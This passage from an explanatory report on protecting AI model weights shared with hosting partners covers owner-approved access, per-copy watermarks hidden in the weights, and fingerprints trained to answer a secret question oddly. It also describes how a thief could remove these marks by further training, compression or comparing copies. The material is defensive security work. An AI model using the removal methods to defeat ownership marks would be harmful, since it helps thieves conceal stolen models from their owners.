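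At a partner's site, both people would normally work for the partner. Requiring two people protects against one dishonest administrator, but it does little to prevent a theft that the partner's managers want, because both people answer to the same executives. The weights' owner would be much safer if one of its own employees had to approve each request. Google and Microsoft already sell services that let cloud customers approve some kinds of access by the provider's staff, with exceptions for emergencies and legal demands. Anthropic's requirement that partners have "access approval controls" could refer to something similar, or to approval by the partner's own staff.

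Giving the owner a veto can delay urgent repairs. A host's engineer who needs to fix a failing service at night would have to wait for someone at the owner to respond. The owner also sees only the requests that go through the approval system. To find out whether administrators can bypass that system, the owner would need an outside tester with an administrator's account, or attestation that the machine runs software that doesn't allow a bypass.

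### Marking each copy

If every host has an identical file, the owner can't tell which host a leaked copy came from. To make copies traceable, the owner can give each host a slightly different version. It picks a secret set of weights and adjusts each one slightly up or down, so that the changes encode a number identifying the host. The changes are too small to affect the model's answers noticeably. To read the number, the owner needs the leaked weights and the secret record of which weights it changed.

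Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit number in one layer of a small model, which is long enough to record the time and the copy's intended data centre or server. An owner could therefore mark each server's copy separately, which would narrow an investigation from a whole company to one machine. Calculating the mark took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. They also added extra digits to help correct errors, and chose changes to the weights that later training would disturb as little as possible.

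The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of its raw bits were misread, and the full number was recovered correctly. But a thief could easily train for longer. Brown and colleagues used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many, to repair the model they had shrunk 16-fold.

The watermark experiment did not test compression or deliberate attempts at removal. Compression discards fine detail, which could erase the small changes that form the watermark, though a mark spread over enough weights might still be detectable on average. The leaked Mistral file was both compressed and watermarked, but the company's chief executive did not say whether the company used the watermark to find the source.

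Sharing with more partners also gives thieves more copies to compare. Someone with two versions can see where they differ and alter those weights to hide the identifying marks, so the owner needs marks designed to survive comparison. An honest host may also damage a mark when it converts the weights to a format that suits its chips. If the owner checks the host's answers against a trusted machine's, that machine should run the same marked version, or the marks could cause mismatches.

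A mark in the weights is useful only if the owner can get hold of the leaked file, and a thief may keep the file private and sell access to the model. To prepare for that case, the owner can train each copy to give an odd answer to a secret question, then put the question to any service it suspects. This kind of mark is often called a fingerprint. A thief can try to remove it with further training or filter out strange answers.

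### What a traced leak gives the owner

Reliable marks identifying each host's copy would give hosts more reason to be careful, because they would help the owner prove which host lost the file and claim damages. The marks would do much less to deter an intelligence service, which would use the model in secret and has no obligations to the owner.

A mark identifies which copy leaked, but not who took it. The host may have stolen the weights, employed the thief or been broken into. The host may also argue that the leak came from the owner, which made the marked file and could have kept it. To prepare for this dispute, the owner could deposit the secret pattern with an independent party before delivery and delete its own copy of the marked file afterwards.

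Of the three controls, tracing needs the least cooperation from the host, because the owner adds the mark before sending the weights and can check that it is there. Tracing can't recover stolen weights, but the owner can use it to identify the host whose copy leaked and withhold the next model from that host until someone has found how the weights got out.
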